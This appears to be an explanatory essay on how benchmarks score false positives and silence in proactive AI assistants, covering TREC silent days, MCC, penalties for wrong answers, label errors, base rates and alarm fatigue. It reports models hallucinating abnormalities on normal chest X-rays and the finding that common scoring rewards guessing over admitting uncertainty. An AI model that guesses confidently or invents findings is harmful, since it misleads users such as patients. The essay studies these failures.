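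On an ordinary day, a system's score was the average value of the tweets it sent. A highly relevant tweet was worth one point, a relevant tweet half a point, and any other tweet nothing. Delay reduced a tweet's value, and repeats earned no credit. On a silent day, a system got one point if it sent nothing and zero otherwise.

An empty run, which never sends a tweet, scored 0.2471 under these rules, and most of the systems in the evaluation scored no higher. The empty run could earn points only on silent days, so about a quarter of the combinations of user profile and day must have been silent.

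Tan and colleagues compared this rule with one that gives every system zero on a silent day. They found no discernible relationship between systems' scores under the two rules. Under the official rule, many systems that sent a lot of relevant tweets ranked below systems that sent few, often because they sent something every day. Several systems in the middle of the ranking sent almost nothing and scored about the same as the empty run. Under the alternative rule, systems that sent more relevant tweets tended to score higher.

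Both rules have arguments in their favor. A user who follows many topics doesn't want a stream of pointless notifications, which is a good reason to reward silence. But the user can't tell whether a quiet day had no news or the system missed it, and so has no reason to feel grateful for the silence. Tan and colleagues also object that the official rule makes systems hard to tune, because the score drops from one to zero at the first tweet.

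TREC continued the task in 2016 and 2017 and scored delay separately. Hubert, Moreno and colleagues (2017), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About TREC RTS*, describe three versions of the main measure, expected gain (EG), which differ only on silent days. A system could send at most ten tweets per profile per day:

| Unwanted tweets on a silent day | EG-0 | EG-1 | EG-p |
|---|---|---|---|
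| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sending tweets on a silent day does not lower a system's EG-0 score. The organisers dropped EG-0 after 2016. EG-1 was the official measure in 2016 and EG-p in 2017. In an example from Hubert and colleagues, a system that sends one unwanted tweet on each of two silent days out of five scores 0.33 with EG-1 but 0.69 with EG-p.

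Under both EG-1 and EG-p, an empty run's score is the share of silent days. EG-p therefore makes it easier for an imperfect system to beat the empty run, but it doesn't reduce the points that the empty run gets for doing nothing. A policy that never speaks likewise gets 6.5 points in *InteractionBench*.

Hubert and colleagues also found that the official program assigned each tweet to the day it was posted rather than the day the system sent it. A system could therefore send the previous day's tweet on a silent day, disturb the user and still get a perfect score for silence. Silent days could also differ between systems. Once a system had reported an event, further tweets about it counted as irrelevant, so a day with only repeats was silent for that system but not for one that had missed the event.

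### What each way of combining scores rewards

Suppose that a test has equal numbers of positive and negative inputs, and that any response to a positive input has the right content. The table shows how three policies that ignore the input would score under different scoring rules. The last row gives points per 100 inputs, and the other rows give percentages.

| Rule | Always speaks | Never speaks | Speaks at random half the time |
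|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled F1 | 67 | 0 | 50 |
| Average of recall and restraint | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Product of recall and restraint | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Harmonic mean of recall and restraint | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pass only if both members of a matched pair are right | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 1 point for a hit, −3 for a false positive, 0 for silence | −100 | 0 | −50 |

(Restraint here is the share of negative inputs on which the policy stays silent.)

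An average gives useless policies a score of 50%. This is harmless if readers know that 50% means chance, as with balanced accuracy, but misleading if they expect a useless system to score zero.

Benchmark designers like the product and the harmonic mean of recall and restraint because they give zero to both extreme policies. But these scores penalise imbalance, and a model can be balanced without being able to tell the two kinds of input apart. In the phone-assistant test with Qwen3.5-9B, a method that retrieved similar past records made a suggestion in 34% of the positive situations and 34% of the negative ones, so it couldn't tell them apart at all. Its product of recall and restraint is 0.34 × 0.66, or 22%. Supplying the latest records did slightly better than chance, with suggestions in 95.3% of the positive situations and 90% of the negative ones, but its product is only 0.953 × 0.10,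 or about 10%. Ranking by product would therefore put the retrieval method well ahead.

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, use a product that avoids this. SAM 3 is a model from Meta that outlines every object in a picture that matches a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". In its main image test, 84.4% of the pairs of picture and phrase are negative because the object isn't there. The combined score has two factors. One is F1 for the outlines, calculated only on positive pairs. The other is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for the simpler question of whether the model outlined anything:

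MCC = (hits × correct silences − false positives × misses) / √(product of the four row and column totals)

For a model with 18 hits, 2 misses, 12 false positives and 68 correct silences, MCC is 1,200 / √(20 × 80 × 30 × 70), or about 0.65. MCC is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for any policy that responds equally often to inputs with and without something to act on, such as one that responds at random. For a policy that always or never responds, the formula gives 0/0, which testers usually set to 0. Multiplying by MCC therefore gives all three policies in the table above a score of zero.

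These are some of the results, averaged over seven kinds of picture:

| System | F1 on positive pairs | MCC | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 77.0 | 0.94 | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| OWLv2 | 42.0 | 0.57 | 24.6 |
| DINO-X | 55.2 | 0.38 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.1 | 0.29 | 13.0 |

Gemini, the only general-purpose language model here, is better than OWLv2 at outlining objects that are in the picture, so it would have scored higher on a test with only positive pairs. But it often outlines objects that aren't there, which brings its combined score down to about half of OWLv2's.

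The two factors also help show what a change in training does. When Carion and colleagues trained a version of SAM 3 with up to 30 hard negative phrases per picture, MCC rose from 0.44 to 0.68 while F1 on positive pairs stayed at about 62 to 63. The combined score rose from 28.3 to 43.0, and nearly all of the gain came from better decisions about whether the object was there.

MCC depends on the base rate. A model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have an MCC of 0.80 on a balanced test but about 0.70 with this test's proportions. MCC can also be slightly negative, as it was for one version of OWLv2 on a set of underwater pictures. In that case, better outlines would have made the combined score worse.

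Song and colleagues' *InteractionBench* combines a harmonic mean with an average in its score, and none of its six scripted policies scores above 15.6 out of 100. But Qwen3-VL-8B, given the instruction without the video, scores 15.7, higher than three systems that received the video (VideoLLM-online and LiveCC with 14.5 each, and Flash-VStream with 14.3). A score in that range therefore isn't evidence that a system uses the video.

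Requiring a model to pass both members of a matched pair, as *FINER* does for questions about still images, shows how often it gets both right, which the other rules can't show. A model that is right on 80% of positive inputs and 80% of their negative partners could pass anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same pairs. It would pass 64% if the mistakes were independent. However, each pair yields only one pass or fail. With the 53 suites in *InteractionBench*, a single suite changes the pass rate by almost two percentage points.

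### Changing one formula in PIRA-Bench

PIRA-Bench multiplies average F1 by a noise score, and Chai and colleagues could reasonably have left the logarithm out of its formula. A noise score of 1 / (1 + FPS), where FPS is the number of invented tasks per negative input, also runs from 1 down to 0 but falls faster. The published figures are enough to recalculate the ranking with this stricter penalty, and also with a harmonic mean or an average of the two original parts:

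| Model, with PIRF | Published score | Stricter penalty | Harmonic mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.8 | 28.1 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.7 | 17.0 | 50.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.0 | 15.2 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 23.7 | 16.6 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| A model that never proposes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

Seed-1.8 ranks first and Gemini second in every version of the score. GPT-5.2 is better at finding real tasks, but Qwen3.5-Plus invents fewer, so the stricter penalty moves Qwen3.5-Plus from fourth place to third, ahead of GPT-5.2. The two tie under the harmonic mean. Their order depends on how heavily invented tasks should be penalized, which can't be determined from the benchmark.

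An average would be a poor choice here because a model that never proposes anything would score 50.0, higher than both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus in the last column.

The stricter penalty also weakens one of the paper's conclusions for Gemini. PIRF, the paper's own framework, raised Gemini's published score by 3.3 points, but under the stricter penalty it raises the score only from 16.3 to 17.0. The conclusion gets stronger for GPT-5.2, whose score more than triples with PIRF, from 4.5 to 15.2.

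### Putting a price on wrong answers

All of these rules weigh misses against false positives without stating the relative weight. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes making it explicit. The paper is about factual questions in text, where most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so the best strategy for maximizing the score is never to admit uncertainty.

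They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring it like this:

- A correct answer earns 1 point.
- "I don't know" earns 0 points.
- A wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

If the model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t). This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t, so answering pays off only above the stated confidence. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two-thirds.)

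The same scoring works for the phone-assistant test if silence earns nothing and a suggestion counts as right whenever one was due. These are the points per 100 situations with Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Method | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest | 37 | −27 | −217 |
| Three latest records | 36 | −26 | −213 |
| HIM-Agent | 37 | −8 | −143 |
| ExpActivator | 43 | 20 | −49 |
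| Never suggest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a false-positive penalty of 1, always suggesting something works fairly well because more than half of the situations call for a suggestion. At a penalty of 3, ExpActivator is the only method worth using. At a penalty of 9, the user would be better off without any of the methods, although ExpActivator might do better with a higher threshold, since its current one was set without knowing the penalty.

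This is close to gain minus pain, a secondary measure that TREC used in 2016 and 2017. It gave a system credit for each relevant tweet and subtracted a penalty for each irrelevant one. TREC used three weightings, in which the penalty was about twice the credit, equal to it, or about half of it. An empty run scored zero every day, whether or not the day was silent.

A tester must also decide whether correct silence earns a point. In the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, "I don't know" earns nothing, but on a negative input "there is no X-ray attached" is a correct answer and arguably deserves a point. Giving that point calls for more caution than penalising false positives does alone. With a penalty of 1, a model should respond when it is more than 50% confident if correct silence earns nothing, but only when it is more than 67% confident if correct silence earns a point.

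### One number or two

Researchers disagree about whether to publish a single score. The best argument for one concerns developers' incentives. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers optimise models for these main scores, so a separate hallucination score will have little effect as long as the others reward guessing. They would rather change the scoring of established benchmarks than add new tests. They don't show experimentally that this would make models more restrained, but it is plausible, because a developer can more easily ignore a separate hallucination score than a lower rank on a main benchmark.

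Chai and colleagues say they multiply their two parts for a similar reason, so that a model has to do well on both to come first. If a benchmark publishes recall and restraint in separate columns, a model can top the recall column by always speaking or the restraint column by never speaking.

One argument for separate scores is that any single score sets the same penalty for a false positive for every user. Someone watching over a frail relative may accept ten false alarms to catch one fall, while someone in a meeting may not accept any. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, which varies with the application and the user, and that any stated threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Tan and colleagues could not say which of their two rules was better without studies of real users, so they reported both throughout.

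Separate scores also show what needs fixing. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction* (2026), the paper on the live-video system JoyAI-VL, has a benchmark with five scores: speaking when an event calls for it, staying quiet when nothing does, delay, correctness and long-term memory. JoyAI-VL came last of the compared systems on staying quiet, with 55.10, which the paper describes as an exception to its other results. An average over the five scores could easily have hidden this. The test is small, though, with 75 items.

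*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) combines only some of its measures into a single score. It tests whether text-only shopping assistants notice a faulty request, such as one for a book in large print when the catalogue doesn't list print sizes. The score is the share of faults that a model notices, multiplied by the harmonic mean of its marks for identifying the fault and for handling it. *RPCBench* reports separately whether the reply sticks to the evidence. Qwen3.5-Plus ranks first on the combined score, while GPT-5.5 ranks fourth on that score but first on sticking to the evidence. Every request in the test is faulty, so the combined score can't penalise false alarms, and a model that objected to all requests, including reasonable ones, would have a perfect detection rate.

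The incentive argument supports ranking models by a score that includes false positives, but it doesn't justify leaving out the score's components. Readers can calculate F1, balanced accuracy, MCC or a score with their own penalty from the recall, the false-positive rate and the number of inputs of each kind, but they can't tell from an F1 of 81% alone whether an assistant interrupts 36% or 100% of the time when it should stay silent. Readers can check the order of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus only because Chai and colleagues published both components of their score.

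## What a measured false-positive rate says about real use

A false-positive rate of 5% on a benchmark means that the grader found a false positive on 5% of the inputs labelled negative. Users will see the same rate only if the labels and grading are right, the test has enough negative inputs, and those inputs resemble the ones in daily use. Even then, whether 5% is low enough depends on how rare real signals are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

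### Negative inputs that contain something

If a clip labelled as safe actually shows a hazard, a model that correctly warns about it gets a false positive. Suppose 3 out of 100 negative inputs have the wrong label. A model that responds to 2% of the true negatives and also notices all three hidden signals has a measured rate of:

(97 × 2% + 3) / 100 = 4.9%

That is about two and a half times the true rate. If the model responded to half of the true negatives, the same three wrong labels would raise its measured rate only from 50% to 51.5%. Wrong labels therefore distort comparisons between good models the most. They can even reverse the ranking, because a model that missed all three hidden signals would have a measured rate of only 1.9%.

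Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked the labels of POPE, the yes/no test of objects in photographs. Two people looked again at all 500 pictures and agreed on a new label for each question. Among the questions where "no" was supposed to be right, the share of errors depended on how the original team had picked the absent object:

| Absent object picked from | Object is actually there | Ambiguous |
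|---|---|---|
| All objects, at random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| The most common objects | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Objects that usually appear with those in the picture | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The more plausible the object, the more often its "absent" label was wrong or debatable. In some pictures, the first annotators had missed a person in the background or a strip of carrot in a salad. In others, the answer depended on whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

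The labels on the positive questions were worse, with 9.3% wrong and 13.8% ambiguous. Correcting them made about 140 questions negative, many of them near misses such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. On the random version of the test, this raised the false-positive rate of InternVL2.5-26B from 4.0% to 6.9%. Its rank by average F1 fell from first to tenth out of 17 models.

As models improve, label errors make up more of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) reports 234 wrong answers that a system gave on POPE after a single view of the picture. With the corrected labels, 137 of them were right and another 41 were ambiguous, which leaves 56 real mistakes. (The count includes misses as well as false positives.)

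People can't check every label in a very large test. For *FINER*, Xiao and colleagues had language models write four alternatives, meant to be false, for each object, attribute and relation in their pictures, more than 400,000 in total. The language models worked from text alone, so some of the alternatives were true. For a wall in one picture, the alternative was "ground", but the ground was plainly visible too.

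To find such cases, the team gave a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the picture with the true phrase and its four alternatives, and asked it to choose. They then calculated the entropy of its answer:

entropy = −sum of p × ln(p) over the five options

Here p is the probability the model gives an option. Entropy is 0 if the model gives one option all the probability and about 1.61 if it gives all five options equal probability. A wrong choice with low entropy suggests that the alternative is in the picture. The model chose "ground" with an entropy of 0.0119, so the language model replaced it with "ceiling". The team did the same for every wrong choice below a set entropy, replacing about 9,100 alternatives, or 2%. Some of those had been valid, but replacing them does no harm.

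A person set the cut-offs by inspecting the model's wrong choices ten at a time, starting with the most confident, and stopping when a batch contained no bad negatives. Ten is a small sample, and the method also misses pictures where an alternative phrase fits but the model picks the true one. After the replacements, the model chose the true phrase 83% to 94% of the time, depending on the kind of phrase and the picture collection. The remaining cases include both bad negatives and model mistakes, so they don't give an error rate for the labels.

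Strict screening has a drawback too. Zhao and colleagues dropped any clip with a hint of danger, which also removed scenes that a camera in a real home or car would record all the time.

### Judging whether the model said nothing

For a chat assistant, silence on a negative input usually means an ordinary reply without an unwanted remark. This is hard for a judge model to confirm because it would have to rule out everything the assistant might wrongly have mentioned. On a positive input, the judge can compare the reply with a reference answer.

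*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for text conversations. It tests whether an assistant brings up something the user mentioned earlier. In one scenario, a user puts a cello in the trunk of a taxi and later says they have arrived, so the assistant should remind them about the cello. In the negative version, the driver has already reminded them. Of the 1,265 tasks, 289 are negative.

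In both versions, the judge, GPT-4o, is asked whether the reply reminds the user to take the cello, so it never has to reason about an absence. "Yes" counts as a hit in the first version and a false positive in the second.

Some negatives also required limiting what the judge sees. If the user has a spending limit of $50, the positive version might have an order for $80 and the negative version one for $30. A judge that saw the $30 order would be confused if asked whether the reply warns of overspending. For these tasks, the team shows the judge only the reply and the reminder to look for.

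This makes the judge's task easier but narrows what counts as a false positive. An assistant that said nothing about the cello but warned the user about an imaginary umbrella would pass. *Omni-Life*, the live-video benchmark, counts any non-empty output as a false positive. For the same assistant, the first method would tend to give too low a rate and the second too high.

Even people find negatives harder to grade. Two *TriggerBench* researchers independently graded 104 replies. They agreed on 39 or 40 of the 40 replies in each of the two positive groups, but on only 22 of the 24 negatives. The judge matched each researcher on 93% to 94% of all replies. Twenty-four negatives are too few to show whether the judge wrongly flags 1% or 10% of correct silences. Such errors inflate the false-positive rate, as wrong labels do.

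A judge can also look accurate while being almost useless on clean outputs. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) used Gemini to find hallucinations in descriptions of chest X-rays and compared it with human graders on 210 descriptions. The judge's F1 was 0.907, but it flagged 34 of the 38 descriptions that the human graders considered clean. A judge that flagged every description would have had an F1 of 0.901. Wang and Li attribute the judge's low chance-corrected agreement with the human graders to the small number of clean descriptions. The small number explains part of the low agreement, but flagging 34 of 38 clean descriptions is a poor result whatever share of the sample is clean.

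The tester also has to decide how to treat hedged answers, which the Stanford study of missing images didn't count as mirages. For real use, it makes sense to judge a hedged answer by what the reader would do next. A patient who reads "this may be a hairline fracture" will probably call a doctor, so on a normal X-ray that answer is a false positive, unlike "I can't tell from this picture."

Stray characters matter only if they reach the user, and a harmless remark becomes annoying only when repeated. If testers label these two kinds of output separately, they can publish the false-positive rate with and without them.

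### How many negative inputs are enough

A model that makes no mistakes on a small test may still have a substantial false-positive rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false positives on n independent inputs is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. These are the bounds for some of the negative sets, if a model got everything right:

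| Negative set | Inputs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Room tone in Zolkepli's Whisper benchmark | 42 | 7.1% |
| *InteractionBench* | 69 | 4.3% |
| *Omni-Life* | 110 | 2.7% |
| *PaSBench-Video* | 259 | 1.2% |
| *TriggerBench* | 289 | 1.0% |

For the ten wrong choices that the *FINER* team inspected at each step, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%. The limit is higher when a sample of the same size contains one mistake. Zolkepli's best Whisper model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, or 2.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 12.6%.

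These bounds also assume that the inputs are independent and come from the same kind of scene as in real use. Only 17 of the silent clips in *Omni-Life* are real recordings, and a system that stayed silent on all 17 could still have a false-positive rate of up to 16% on real recordings.

For an assistant that runs all day, the total length of the recordings matters more than their number. If the 259 safe clips in *PaSBench-Video* average about 35 seconds, their median length, they add up to about two and a half hours. The same rule of three applies to time, so a model with no false positives in that period could still average up to 1.2 per hour, or about 19 unnecessary warnings over a 16-hour day.

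### Base rates

Suppose an assistant has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and that one input in 100 calls for a response. Bayes' rule gives the share of its responses that are right, with b for the base rate:

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

= 0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 14%

In 10,000 inputs, the assistant would respond correctly to 80 of the 100 real signals and wrongly to 495 of the other 9,900. About six out of seven responses would be false positives. The same assistant would look far better at the base rates that benchmarks use:

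| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 65% (*PaSBench-Video*) | 97% |
| 50% (POPE) | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

Positives make up an even larger share of many of the other tests than of *PaSBench-Video*: 68% of the situations in *PersonalAlign*, 77% of the tasks in *TriggerBench* and 93% of the items in *InteractionBench*. This is reasonable, because a test with one positive in 1,000 would need a huge number of inputs to measure recall. As a result, though, we can learn little about an always-on assistant from precision or F1 on these tests.

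A 16-hour day contains 1,920 half-minute clips. If ten of them call for a response, the assistant above would get eight right and respond wrongly to about 96 others, so 8% of its responses would be right. For half of its responses to be right, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.4% per clip. A tester would need more than 700 negative clips with no false positives to show a rate that low, nearly three times as many negative clips as *PaSBench-Video* has.

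Axelsson (1999) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. His example is a small network that logs a million records a day. It is attacked twice a day, and each attack leaves traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are positive. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. When signals are this rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than recall. Lowering recall to 70% would reduce the share of real alarms only to 58%. If the detector still caught every attack but had a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%.

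The fallacy is to ignore the base rate when interpreting an alarm. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

A model's own probability estimates need the same correction. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for this, which is simplest in terms of odds (the probability of a signal divided by the probability of no signal):

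new odds = old odds × odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate

Suppose a model's estimates are accurate on a test where 65% of the inputs are positive, and it gives one input a 90% chance of being a real signal. If only 1% of inputs are positive in real use, the correct probability for the same input is about 5%.

Elkan's formula assumes that only the proportions of positives and negatives change, not what they look like. This is rarely true. A camera in a living room records mostly empty rooms and people on sofas, which are easier to classify than the difficult near misses that researchers choose. The false-positive rate may therefore be lower in use than on the benchmark.

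If a benchmark publishes false-positive rates for each kind of scene, a developer can partly adjust for how often users encounter each one. In *PaSBench-Video*, Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 81.9% in driving scenes and 22.7% in daily life, and 46.7% on the benchmark overall. Weighted by time, the rate for someone who spends one hour driving and 15 hours at home would be about 26%.

### Findings on normal chest X-rays

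Models also invent diagnoses for real medical images, not only for missing ones. Wang and Li gave six models 856 chest X-rays from a hospital collection and asked them to describe the image, answer a yes/no question about one abnormality, and suggest possible diagnoses. For 153 of the X-rays, software that reads radiologists' reports had found no sign of any of the study's 12 abnormalities. GPT-5.1 invented at least one abnormality in 54.0% of its replies about these X-rays, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 89.1%.

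These rates are hard to interpret because asking a model for possible diagnoses encourages it to name diseases, even when the image is normal. Across all the X-rays, the error-checking program flagged at least 96% of the general-purpose models' replies to this request. But even if it had flagged every such reply about the normal images, GPT-5.1 would still have invented something in at least 31% of its other replies about those images, and Gemini in about 84%.

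The yes/no questions are a better test. The published error rates and balanced accuracies imply roughly these figures:

| Model | Says yes when the abnormality is present | Says yes when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 67% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 21% | 11% |

LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini answered "yes" to almost every question, so their answers contain very little information about the image. GPT-5.1 could tell the cases apart to some extent. The correct answer was "yes" for 79% of the questions, and 93% of GPT-5.1's "yes" answers were right. If a clinic asked the same question about an abnormality that only one patient in 100 has, about 3% of its "yes" answers would be right.

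Some labels may be wrong, since radiologists don't mention everything in a report, but this can't explain a rate of 93%. Wang and Li also conclude that normal X-rays lead to the most severe errors. The evidence for that is weaker because it depends mostly on severity ratings from the same judge that flagged nearly all of the clean descriptions.

### What each mistake costs

Whether a precision of 14% is acceptable depends on the costs. Suppose a false positive costs C_fp, a miss costs C_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of a real signal is q, a response has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_fp, while silence has an expected cost of q × C_miss. The response is cheaper if:

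q > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

Elkan derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have a cost. Only the ratio of the costs matters, and the best decision may be to act on an unlikely possibility. For example, a bank can reasonably refuse a very large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The table applies the rule to two products with invented costs. Both use the assistant from the Bayes example, with 495 false positives and 20 misses in 10,000 inputs:

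| | Safety monitor | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false positive | 1 | 3 |
| Cost of a miss | 99 | 1 |
| Respond if the probability is above | 1% | 75% |
| Total cost with the assistant | 2,475 | 1,505 |
| Total cost if it never responds | 9,900 | 100 |

For the safety monitor, a missed fall is as bad as 99 false alarms, so the monitor is well worth having even though most of its alarms are false. The shopping assistant interrupts people to save them a little money, and users would be better off if it said nothing.

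A tester can easily count the same loss twice. Elkan's example is a well-known credit dataset that assigns a bank a loss of 1 unit for refusing a good customer and none for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. The 1 unit is profit the bank failed to make. Similarly, a shopping assistant that misses a discount leaves its user no worse off than someone without an assistant. If a tester gives it 1 point for finding the discount and also takes away 1 point for missing it, the threshold in the example drops from 75% to 60%. But a miss by a safety monitor can be worse than having no monitor if the family has stopped checking on a relative because the monitor is there.

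The rule also needs a reliable value for q, and a model's stated confidence often isn't one. In the chest X-ray study, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was 100% in 89% of its replies, and 73.6% of those replies contained a hallucination. A developer would have to compare the model's confidence scores with actual outcomes before using them as q.

Telling the model in the prompt how serious each kind of error is is a poor substitute. Using *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that false alarms would be heavily penalised. Its false-positive rate fell from 58% to 45%, but it also missed more real cases, especially when the user's last message also contained another request. Recall fell from 92% to 57% for those messages, and from 99% to 95% for messages without another request.

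### Alarm fatigue

The cost rule treats every false positive as equally harmful, but people who hear many false alarms start to ignore the real ones. Axelsson expected security staff to do this even if they had time to investigate every alarm. Axelsson also mentions that burglars were long advised to defeat alarm systems during the day, when guards are used to false alarms.

The best evidence comes from hospitals. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and found that 88.8% were false, a precision of 11.2%.

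Many of the true alarms required no action either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Researchers filmed 551 hours of care in a children's hospital, and only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

Slow responses could mean that nurses correctly recognise which alarms are unimportant, but there is also evidence of harm. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. In interviews for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, one nurse admitted silencing a repeated alarm without checking the patient. Another described a colleague who missed a sudden drop in blood pressure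 because the alarm was off.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* cites psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore frequent false alarms or respond to them more slowly. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 studies and reports similar effects. In one of them, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review included studies regardless of quality, and much of the evidence is nurses' own impressions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

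Nobody in these studies used a multimodal assistant, and someone at home can switch off an annoying assistant more easily than a nurse can switch off a heart monitor. But when a person has to act on an alarm, the useful measure is recall multiplied by the share of real alarms that people respond to. If a monitor detects 80% of emergencies but people ignore half of its real alarms, help comes in only 40% of emergencies. If another monitor detects 60% but has few false alarms, so that people respond to 90% of the real ones, help comes in 54%.
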